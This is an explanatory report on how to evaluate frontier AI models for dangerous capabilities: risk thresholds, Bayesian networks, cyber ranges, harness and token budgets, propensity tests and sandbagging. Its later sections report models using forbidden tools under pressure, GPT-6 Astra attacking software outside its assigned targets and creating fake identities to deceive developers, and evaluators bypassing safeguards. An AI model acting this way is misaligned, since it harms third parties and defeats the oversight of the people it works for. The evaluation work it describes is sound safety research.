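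The ladder highlights what is still missing after the model has helped. For example, a model may be able to explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply centrifuges. CSIS therefore recommends recording the remaining human work and physical constraints alongside the bottleneck that the model weakens. The ladder does not show how much each rung matters, so an evaluator also needs at least rough numbers.

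### Finding the bottleneck

Suppose an attack on a water company takes five steps, and an insider without AI has these chances of completing each one. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1. Run a malicious program on a work computer | 0.9 |
| 2. Find the machines that control the pumps | 0.8 |
| 3. Reach those machines without setting off an alarm | 0.05 |
| 4. Take control of them | 0.7 |
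| 5. Interrupt the water supply before staff intervene | 0.6 |

The chance of completing the whole attack is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 1.5%. If a model raises the third step from 0.05 to 0.4, the overall chance rises to 12.1%, eight times as high. If it instead makes the second step certain, that chance rises by only a quarter, to 1.9%.

Multiplying one step's chance of success by some factor multiplies the total chance by the same factor, and a step with chance *p* can improve by a factor of at most 1/*p*. The third step, lateral movement, could therefore improve twentyfold. Even a model that made the other four steps certain would multiply the total by only 3.3, to 5%. An evaluator with time for only one test should test lateral movement, if a model could plausibly help with it. A step that is hard because the attacker needs a rare material may have just as much room for improvement,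 but a model may be unable to improve it.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another. This is often false because the same skills help with several steps. Suppose that one insider in ten is highly skilled, and that only they can complete step three, with a chance of 0.5. The average for all insiders is still 0.05. But if the skilled insiders always succeed at step four, the chance of success there is 1.0 instead of 0.7 for everyone who reaches it, which raises the overall chance of success to 2.2%. A model can also link the steps in this way by helping with several of them.

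### Setting the threshold

An evaluator can derive a threshold from a level of risk that the decision-maker would not accept, or from a baseline such as what attackers can already do. Gekker and colleagues say that in either case it needs three properties:

- It is reasonably convenient to measure. If the threshold is "high-school level", at least an expert should be able to recognise that level.
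- It corresponds closely to the threat. There must be a reason to think that a model at this level makes the harm more likely.
- It is reasonably easy to resolve. Experts who examine the results should agree on whether the model has passed it.

They consider the last property crucial because disputes about what a threshold means do much less damage while people are designing the test than when a release depends on the answer.

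For the insider, they start from the defences. If ordinary security software would catch a model's malicious code before it did any harm, the model would probably not be much use against a monitored network. They therefore suggest a possible threshold of writing code that moves through the network and causes damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. Evaluators can run the code against the security products that local rules require, which ties the threshold closely to the threat.

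In the invented chain, a 10% chance at step three gives an overall chance of about 3%, twice the starting figure. An official willing to accept an overall chance of up to 5% could set the threshold for step three at about 16.5%. Working backwards like this turns a tolerance for risk into a level of capability that a test can measure, although the threshold is only as reliable as the other four numbers.

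The suggested threshold combines two abilities, which is a weakness. A model that moved through the network undetected in 30% of attempts but caused damage in only 5% would fall below it, even though it clearly had the ability that Gekker and colleagues identified as critical. Recording the two results separately would solve this.

Testing a 10% threshold also takes many attempts. A model that succeeds exactly 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all of ten independent attempts. Evaluators would need 29 straight failures before they could say with 95% confidence that the success rate was below 10%, and even then only for the conditions they tested. Whether 10% is low enough depends on what happens after a failure. At a 10% success rate, an insider who could try five times without anyone noticing would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once.

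Company thresholds often lack the third property. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the thresholds for hacking and found that they often use words such as "meaningful" and "significant" without defining them. Two experts could reasonably disagree about whether the same test results amounted to "sufficient uplift". Many frameworks also compare a new model with earlier AI systems, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

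A few thresholds are more precise. Magic's threshold refers to a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's costs for discovering new flaws or breaking into critical infrastructure. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing important hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

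### What Bayesian networks add

Jackson and colleagues also object that most thresholds are strict cut-offs with no probabilities attached. They propose **Bayesian networks**, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second's possible states. A network can therefore represent links that the simple chain leaves out, such as a single skill that affects several steps.

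Evaluators can also update the estimates when new evidence arrives. In the invented chain, suppose that before testing, they think there is a 20% chance that the model can move laterally. If it can, an insider who uses the model has a 0.4 chance of succeeding at step three. If it can't, the chance stays at 0.05. A model with the ability passes the evaluators' test 80% of the time, and one without it passes 10% of the time. The chances at the other steps stay the same.

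| | Probability that the model has the ability | Chance at step three | Chance of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 12% | 3.6% |
| After a pass | 67% | 28% | 8.6% |
| After a failure | 5% | 7% | 2.1% |

The same calculation shows how much a reassuring result depends on the quality of the test. If poor elicitation meant that a model with the ability passed only half the time, a failure would lower the estimate only to 2.8%, not much below 3.6%.

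A full network would have many more variables. Evaluators could change one at a time to see which affects the total most, or start from an incident and work backwards to its likely causes. Jackson and colleagues explore how to build such a network for phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Their candidate variables include how realistic the messages are, how well attackers can personalise them, and how much of the work they can automate. The evidence comes from many sources, including an experiment in which people clicked on 54% of automated phishing messages, about the same as for messages by human experts and far above the 12% for traditional ones.

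The main difficulty is finding good numbers. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts disagree, and security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. Networks often reduce each step to success or failure, which omits partial progress, and someone has to keep revising them as attacks change. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge these problems and note that no statistical method can determine how much risk is intolerable.

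Gekker and colleagues prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds, because people tend to argue over risk estimates after the results come in. Evaluators could combine the two approaches by using a network to decide which ability to test and where to set the threshold, then fixing the threshold before testing. They would keep most of the benefit of thinking in probabilities, and nobody could lower the estimated risk afterwards by adjusting an assumption.

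### Choosing a form of test

Evaluators can test for a capability in several ways, which differ greatly in cost. The Frontier Model Forum describes bottleneck assessments, which test specific abilities that experts consider necessary for a harm, and threat simulations, which run through a large part of an attack. It treats human uplift trials mainly as one way to simulate a threat, but they differ enough in practice to list separately.

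| Form of test | Example for the insider threat | Cost | What it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Questions about network security | Low; mostly automatic | Comparisons with earlier models | Whether the model can act on what it knows |
| Bottleneck task | Moving between machines in a simulated network | Moderate; experts must choose the task and set its difficulty | If the model fails, a claim that this obstacle remains | Other routes to the harm, and models used in combination |
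| Threat simulation | A whole attack on a replica of the company's network | High | A claim about the attack as a whole, without assuming which step is the bottleneck | Differences between the replica and real targets |
| Human uplift trial | Developers attempt the attack on the replica with and without the model | Very high; needs many participants and often weeks of work | An estimate of how much the model helps people | Small effects, other kinds of user and later models |

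The Frontier Model Forum outlines a sequence that begins with comparing the model to earlier ones, which takes few resources. If the comparison is inconclusive, evaluators can test for specific bottlenecks, and if none seems to remain, they can simulate the threat. The forum notes that real assessments are often less orderly and that evaluators may run several kinds of test in parallel.

Question sets are weak evidence of danger because they leave out most of what an attacker has to do. Some also test the wrong subject. Gekker and colleagues point out that evaluators have often used challenges from CSAW, a well-known hacking competition, although some of them test general computer science, such as finding a path through a maze. A model could improve a lot on such problems without getting better at breaking into networks.

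Scoring needs as much thought as the choice of task. A model that completes 90% of an attack and fails at the end gets zero on a pass/fail score. That may be appropriate when the concern is a model acting alone, which would have to finish the attack itself, but it is misleading when the concern is a person using the model, who may be able to do the last 10%. For the insider, evaluators should give credit for intermediate steps, such as finding the important machines or reaching a second machine.

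A model can also pass or fail a single task by luck. Gekker and colleagues recommend including several overlapping tasks of different difficulty, and varying details such as the type of flaw or the programming language. Tasks somewhat below the threshold are useful because they show how fast models are approaching it.

Expensive tests also have problems. A trial in a well-equipped laboratory removes obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining the equipment. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically to learn about the current generation of models, and using the results to calibrate cheaper tests. This seems the best use of them, since few developers could afford a large trial for every release.

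### Separating knowledge, refusal and harm

Evaluators can also choose a test that suits the threat and still combine different things in one score. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, propose a framework that keeps them apart. They imagine a user with general scientific knowledge, no specialist expertise and ordinary paid access to a model. To misuse it, this person needs the model to know something hazardous, to give way under pressure and to write something usable. FUSE measures each of these separately:

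- **Knowledge** is an estimate from multiple-choice questions, with more weight on which questions a model gets right than in a simple percentage.
- **Defence** is a score from 0 to 100 for how well the model resists a conversation in which another AI system gradually increases the pressure. Higher is safer.
- **Harm** is a pair of numbers: how often the model withholds an answer to a risky question, and how detailed and usable its answers are when it gives them, again from 0 to 100.

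The knowledge score uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*, and the chance of a correct answer is 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(*b* − *θ*)). The 0.25 is the chance of guessing correctly among four options. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly.

Jin and colleagues tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical average knowledge, so a test of knowledge alone would have missed the difference between their defence scores, which were 89.9 and 60.2.

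The share of questions a model answers and the average severity of its answers need to be read together. Multiplying them gives the model's expected harm per question. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every question with an average severity of 69.6, so its expected harm was also 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 10.5% of the questions, but its answers to the rest had an average severity of 77.1, so its expected harm was 69.0. The two models have nearly the same expected harm, but someone who found a way around the refusals would get more severe answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

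Some refusals come from a filter between the model and the user rather than from the model itself. Claude Opus 4.8 withheld 18% of its answers, but nearly all of these were empty replies, which Jin and colleagues attribute to such a filter. Its expected harm was 63.9 counting the empty replies as safe, and 77.2 assuming the model would have answered those questions as it answered the others. The lower figure is more useful for judging the product as it stands, and the higher one for judging what would happen if someone switched off the filter or stole the model.

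Jin and colleagues call the whole profile "dangerous capability", but defence and the rate of withheld answers measure a model's propensities and safeguards. Evaluators setting a capability threshold should look mainly at knowledge and the severity of the answers. Neither measure is very precise. Only 304 of the 3,773 knowledge questions concern specific hazards, and most of the rest are ordinary science. The AI judge's harm scores averaged 18.4 points higher than those of three human experts, but it ranked the answers in a fairly similar order to the experts. The framework is therefore better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether one has passed an absolute threshold.

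The severity score is also limited because it rates text, and an answer that looks usable to a judge may be of little use to someone working in a laboratory.

### From written protocols to the laboratory

Biology offers an unusually good check on whether written tests predict practical success. CSIS describes a study in which people without expertise tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, some using a frontier AI model and others only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one. CSIS mentions the study alongside 2025 findings from Britain's AI Security Institute, but does not name the model or give the number of participants or a margin of error.

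When the odds of success are 4.7 times higher, the increase in probability depends on the starting rate. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have, and if 50% had succeeded, about 82% would have. The help is substantial in either case, but the result concerns a document, and nobody had to carry out the instructions.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the practical part. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models with their safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, says in its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*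 that the models were the leading ones of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, they tried to produce a virus that cannot replicate by itself. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but no instructions for the tasks. They had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

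The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This difference was not significant, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could not rule out that AI cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

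Other measures from the trial suggest some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, and a higher share of its participants completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial does not establish it.

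A study that Zhang describes makes it less likely that the difference between the two studies is due to the models. In that study, novices with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 were about four times as accurate on written biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. The laboratory trial used models of the same generation and roughly the same strength, but found no clear advantage from them.

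Hong and colleagues' records suggest some reasons. The models were good at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. The eight-week duration may also have mattered, because someone without AI can find a workable protocol online in that time, so an early advantage in writing one may largely disappear.

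These results bear on whether a written protocol is a valid proxy for the real task. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a low score on a proxy is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for the real task. For a high score to be alarming, success at the proxy must be nearly sufficient, and the trial suggests that it is not, at least for novices. A high score on a written test is therefore a good reason to run a more realistic test, but a poor basis for estimating how many people could now build a virus.

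Neither study settles the question for later models. Newer models may well write better protocols, but that would not show that they had overcome the practical obstacles. The trial's models are now more than a year old, and their mistakes were part of what held the participants back. Evaluators can check with little effort whether a new model makes the same mistakes by giving it the planning problems the old ones got wrong, such as choosing the right materials. If it also gets them wrong, the trial's result probably still holds for that task. If it gets them right, the trial is no longer very reassuring, and someone needs to run a new one.

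The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory skills. CSIS describes work from August 2026 in which expert researchers used specialised AI models to design the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. Handling cells and equipment is not the main obstacle for a team like that, so a test of how much AI helps novices in a laboratory would not show how much it helps such experts.

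## Designing the context: instructions, tools, harness and budget

After choosing a task and a threshold, evaluators still have to decide what to give the model to work with. In the insider example, the task is to move from one machine to others in a simulated company network. How often the model succeeds depends on its ability, but also on what the evaluators tell it, which programs it can run and how long it can keep trying. If the context is poor, evaluators can miss an ability that an attacker would find. They can also help the model so much that they credit it with work they did themselves.

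### What each part of the context does

| Part of the context | Too little, in the insider test | Too much |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | The model doesn't know which machine it must reach, and stops early | The instructions lay out the route, which was the hard part |
| Background material | The model spends its budget learning what any employee knows | The documents contain the solution |
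| Tools | The model knows which program to run but can't run it | The model has software that no such attacker could get |
| Memory | The model loses track of which machines it has searched | Notes from an earlier run give away the route |
| Retries | One mistyped command ends the run | A checker confirms each correct step, as no real network would |
| Number of attempts | Evaluators miss an attack that works one time in fifty | The model gets more fresh starts than an attacker could make unnoticed |
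| Tokens or time | The run ends while the model is still making progress | The run costs more than the attacker could pay |

Tokens are the fragments of words in which models read and write, and developers usually charge by the token.

A retry happens within a run, as when the model reads an error message and corrects its command. An attempt is a new run from the beginning, usually with no memory of the last one. Retries help a model recover from small mistakes, while extra attempts help when success depends on luck, such as which part of the network the model explores first.

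Memory matters most in long tasks, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and a long attack soon fills that space with the output of old commands. **Compaction** replaces the older material with a shorter version that keeps what the task still needs. GPT-5.5's better results on OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, came from this technique. Those tasks involve many steps and heavy use of tools, so the results give little reason to expect a gain on a short question.

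A test setup with no obvious fault can still give a score that is much too low, because small shortcomings add up. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic studies that test AI models, illustrates this with nine features of a setup, such as its tools and prompts. If each feature alone lets the model show 95% of its ability, all nine together let it show 0.95⁹, or 63%. At 90% each, the figure falls to 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that real features interact and can make up for one another, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

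### Matching the harness to the claim

The right harness depends on the claim an evaluation is meant to support. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI distinguishes three such claims and recommends a different setup for each. The last column of the table below adds the questions each setup leaves unanswered.

| Claim | Setup | What the result does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: the model can do tasks of this type | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | A ranking of models, if each had its own harness |
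| Controlled comparison: model A does better than model B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | A statement of the most that either model can do |
| Safeguard testing: the protections withstand a given attacker | The strongest credible attack within that attacker's budget, including any harness it needs | A statement about more capable attackers |

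The official in the insider example needs strong elicitation, because the decision depends on what a developer could get the system to do. A team deciding which of two new models to test in depth needs a controlled comparison. Problems arise when someone uses one kind of test to support the other kind of claim, for instance by taking a low score in a simple shared harness as evidence that a model can't do something.

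OpenAI cites METR's work on the length of tasks that models can complete as an example of a controlled comparison. METR uses a common set of tasks and a few reusable harnesses. When it added tasks and moved to different testing software, it reported the change and retested the models. Without the retests, readers could not have told whether a higher score came from a better model or from better testing software.

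The results of safeguard tests also depend on the harness. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a general way to bypass the safeguards, then built a harness that applied it throughout a long task. A test limited to single prompts would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were. But OpenAI warns that a test with a far larger budget than the attacker's can exaggerate the danger.

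OpenAI asks outside evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, because users are likely to work with the same interface. That is a sensible minimum. OpenAI also suggests Codex's open-source version as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. This deserves more caution, since a harness developed alongside one company's models may suit them better than it suits other companies' models. Repeating the comparison in a second harness would show whether the ranking changes.

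### How much the harness and budget can change a result

The harness can matter more than the choice of model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the models had to break into a live network. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness then closed the gap between the models. Restricting only the top-ranked model would therefore have achieved very little.

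Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk, and that evaluators should judge the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity consulting, so it has an interest in a high estimate of the threat. But this finding is easier to believe because it undercuts the company's own ranking.

The token budget can have a large effect on performance even when the harness stays the same. OpenAI cites a cyber range evaluation by the AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. Because 59% was the largest gain, it should not be added to every score from tests with smaller budgets.

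Academic studies seem to elicit models' abilities less well than specialist evaluators do, or at least to describe their methods less fully. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They could place the models from 12,668 of these papers on a common capability scale. The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, which is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

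That estimate relies on guessed dates for many of the tests. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the scale, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The findings about reporting are firmer. Only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on, and about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

The audit does not show that any study reached the wrong answer, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the experiments with better models or harnesses. They also did not look specifically at dangerous capabilities. But a decision-maker who reads that "AI fails" at a laboratory planning task should find out which model failed, and with which tools and settings, before being reassured.

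### Repeated attempts

An attacker may need only one success. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attacker who keeps going until an attempt works will make 1/*p* attempts on average. If each costs *c*, the expected cost per success is:

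*c* / *p*

If a model succeeds 2% of the time at $50 per attempt, the expected cost per success is $50 / 0.02, or $2,500. An attacker who pays for 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. A 50% chance takes 35 attempts, or $1,750, and a 95% chance takes 149, or $7,450.

Ten test attempts with this model would all fail 82% of the time, but an attacker with a few thousand dollars could probably succeed. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost per success as well as the success rate.

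The formulas need a reasonable estimate of *p*, which a handful of runs can't provide. The AI Security Institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At those rates, Mythos Preview would need an average of 3.3 attempts per success and GPT-5.5 would need five. But three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, or 15 to 1.5 attempts per success, so the two results do not establish which model is better.

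The independence assumption often fails as well. Suppose that the 2% is an average over many networks, and that the model succeeds 20% of the time on one network in ten and never on the others. An attacker who tries the same randomly chosen network 100 times then has about a 10% chance of success, not 87%. An attacker who would accept any network can move on to the next one. Evaluators should make repeated attempts and report the results for each target separately, because a single average doesn't show whether the successes are concentrated on a few targets.

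### Matching the budget to the attacker, and when to stop

An evaluation meant to rule out misuse should give the model at least what the relevant attacker could give it. The insider profile in the previous section had a budget of $1,000 to $50,000 and one to six months, so a test that spends $100 per model is too small to rule out misuse by such an insider.

A failed attack can alert the defenders, so the risk of detection limits repeated attempts, as money does. Suppose the defenders notice one failed attempt in ten and shut the attacker out. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of ever succeeding is 0.02 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.9), or about 17%, however large the attacker's budget. This limit applies to attacks on a live network, but not to someone looking for flaws in their own copy of a program, who can fail thousands of times without anyone knowing.

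Evaluators can learn a lot about the right budget by plotting performance against spending. Suppose a model completes an average of 10 of an attack's 32 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, a gain close to the largest the institute found. If every further tenfold increase added another six steps, the model would average 22 steps with a billion tokens and all 32 with about 46 billion. At an invented price of $1 per million tokens, the four budgets would cost $10, $100, $1,000 and $46,000, all of which the insider could afford.

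Such a projection is speculative, since the remaining steps may be harder or may need an ability that no increase in budget can provide. It can also be too reassuring, because a model may complete the whole attack in some attempts long before its average reaches the last step. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on The Last Ones but finished the attack three times. Evaluators should therefore plot full completions separately from the average number of steps.

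Results at the largest token budgets are often the least certain. For three of the older models on The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute averaged 15 runs at budgets up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. An apparent rise or plateau there may come from one or two unusual runs.

An evaluator can reasonably stop when any of these is true:

- The model has passed the threshold. More runs would only refine the estimate of its success rate and cost.
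- The budget has reached the most that the relevant attacker could spend, and the harness is at least as good as the attacker's would be.
- Performance has stayed flat over a large increase in budget, perhaps tenfold, and changes to the harness no longer improve it.

The last condition includes the harness because the harness, rather than the model, may be causing the plateau. Without compaction, a model might stop improving because its old notes fill the context window, and more tokens wouldn't help.

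If the evaluators run out of time or money while performance is still rising, they should report the score as a lower bound for that harness and budget, as OpenAI recommends. The official shouldn't treat that score as evidence of safety against anyone with more to spend. The elicitation gap depends on the attacker. If the evaluators reach 20% on a test where a criminal group could reach 35% and a state 60%, the gap is 15 percentage points for the group and 40 for the state. Evaluators can't observe those higher figures directly, but a score that jumps each time they improve the setup is a strong sign that the gap is still large.

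### The Zero Energy test

A recent result shows how much these conditions affect interpretation. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range so far, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one.

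Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the results. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished; a fault in the computing infrastructure cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed in every run.

Several conditions made the task easier or harder:

| Condition | Effect on the result |
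|---|---|
| The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Measures ability, not what users of the public product can do |
| A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems, though no login details | Easier; the attack started from a foothold |
| The network had automated security controls but no team watching it | Easier; the test can't show whether defenders would have caught the model |
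| The models had no internet access | Harder; they couldn't look things up or download tools |
| The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users | Mixed; fewer ways in, but less to search |

The setup error makes the result more relevant to the insider example than to an attack from outside, because an insider also starts with some access and usually a valid login. But success in that example meant reaching the important systems without setting off an alarm, and Zero Energy can't show whether a model would do that with people watching. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. Penalizing the model for setting off alarms would also help, and the AI Security Institute lists the lack of such penalties among the limits of its earlier ranges.

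The cost is low enough for almost any attacker to afford. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Every completed run succeeded, so the cost per success is about the same as the cost per run. The five hours in the headline refers to the best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what an attacker should expect. These costs apply only if the attacker can get a model without its safeguards.

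Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under these conditions. By the same calculation, GPT-5.6 Sol could fail all twelve runs and still have a success rate of up to 22%. The institute acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Other tests suggest a large but not all-or-nothing difference between the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same sets of hacking problems. On one set, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and Sol 14%. On the hard ones, Astra solved 39% and Sol 17%, and neither solved any in the top category. On another set, made up of complete attacks, Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%.

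Zero Energy can exaggerate such differences because an attack succeeds only if every essential step does. If an attack takes ten steps, a model that completes each step 95% of the time would finish about 60% of its attacks, while one that completes each step 60% of the time would finish about 0.6%. In a dozen runs, the second model would very likely score zero, even though it completes each step more often than not.

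The institute concludes that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. This seems right, since the models did not need a planted route and built or repaired their own tools, although the absence of defenders limits what the test shows about real break-ins. The institute describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", and GPT-6.2 Astra may well be able to do more than Zero Energy required.

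### Contexts that invite misconduct

All of this advice is meant to help a model do what evaluators ask. A test of propensity needs a different context, in which nobody asks for harm or someone has forbidden it. When evaluators tell a model to attack a network and it does, they learn almost nothing about whether it would have attacked on its own initiative.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measures propensity using 979 scenarios involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which means a model copying or spreading itself. In each scenario, an AI agent has an ordinary job and two tools that could do it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain what damage it would do. Both tools are simulated, so a model doesn't need any dangerous ability to choose the harmful one.

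The safe tool always returns an error. The agent learns that the fault is in another system and that it can't fix it, so it can finish the job only by using the forbidden tool. If it doesn't use that tool, it receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure from increasingly senior people. Depending on the run, the messages involve deadlines, money, scarce resources, offers of more power, threats to replace the agent, or hints that nobody is checking its work. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point.

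| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Up to full pressure, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models tested | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current ones, but the pattern is still useful for designing tests. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, the models said no more than 99% of the time. Asking a model about its conduct is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behavior.

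The tool names provide the cleanest comparison. In one scenario, the harmful tool's name referred to forcing extra privileges to read some logs, while the alternative referred to enabling direct access to them. The tool's function and the warnings stayed the same. The large rise for o4-mini suggests that it relied heavily on alarming words to recognise a forbidden act.

The effect of pressure is harder to interpret because the full test also gives a model more opportunities to misbehave. There are 13 rounds, including the one without pressure, and a single use of the forbidden tool in any round counts as misconduct. GPT-4o's rate in the first round was 4.7%. If that rate stayed constant and the rounds were independent, the formula for repeated attempts would give a total of 46.5% after 13 rounds, almost exactly the 46.1% observed. Its result is therefore consistent with pressure having no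 effect. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives 39%, far below the observed 78%, so something in the later rounds must have made misconduct more likely. That could be the pressure or the repeated failure of the safe tool. A control group that received neutral messages for 13 rounds would help separate these explanations.

Better tools and larger budgets bring a measured ability closer to the model's true limit, but propensity depends on the situation, so stronger pressure doesn't bring its measurement closer to any true value. A severe test, such as one where the safe tool never works and the model receives a dozen increasingly urgent messages, can reveal weaknesses but can't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work. To estimate that, evaluators need situations about as difficult as those the model will meet in use, and they should report the rate for each level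 of pressure separately.

A context designed to measure ability can also accidentally elicit misconduct. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model's only instruction was to complete a hacking evaluation. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, and the institute switched off the filters that would normally block such activity. The model sometimes went beyond its assigned targets and tampered with software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack). It also created fake identities to deceive developers. Constantin (2026) reports that the model ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations.

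That rate applies to a model given a difficult hacking task and no filters, so it would poorly predict how the model behaves as a writing assistant, for example. It is much more informative for evaluators, whose tests create similar conditions. They should record what a model does outside its instructions even when they only want to know whether it can complete the task.

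## Testing for abilities the model refuses or fails to show

If a model never completes the lateral-movement task from the insider example, even with good tools and a large budget, it may lack the ability. It may also have the ability but be refusing, poorly prompted or **sandbagging** (deliberately underperforming on a test). The official deciding about deployment needs to know which, because the failure is reassuring only if the model lacks the ability.

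### Telling the reasons apart

| Reason for the failure | Observation that points to it | Why it isn't conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | It still fails without refusals, with good examples and after training, while the same treatment works on a similar model that has the ability | Better training might still succeed |
| It refuses | It declines, or its reasoning trace mentions a rule against the task, and a version without refusals succeeds | The two versions may differ in other ways |
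| The evaluators prompted it poorly | Rewording the task or showing the answer format raises the score, including on harmless tasks of the same kind | The new prompt may give away part of the solution |
| It is sandbagging | The score drops when the prompt contains a cue that doesn't affect the difficulty, such as a label marking it as a test | The cue may confuse the model for some other reason |

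Explicit refusals are easy to count. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After further training, the model beat OpenAI's rough baseline for human experts.

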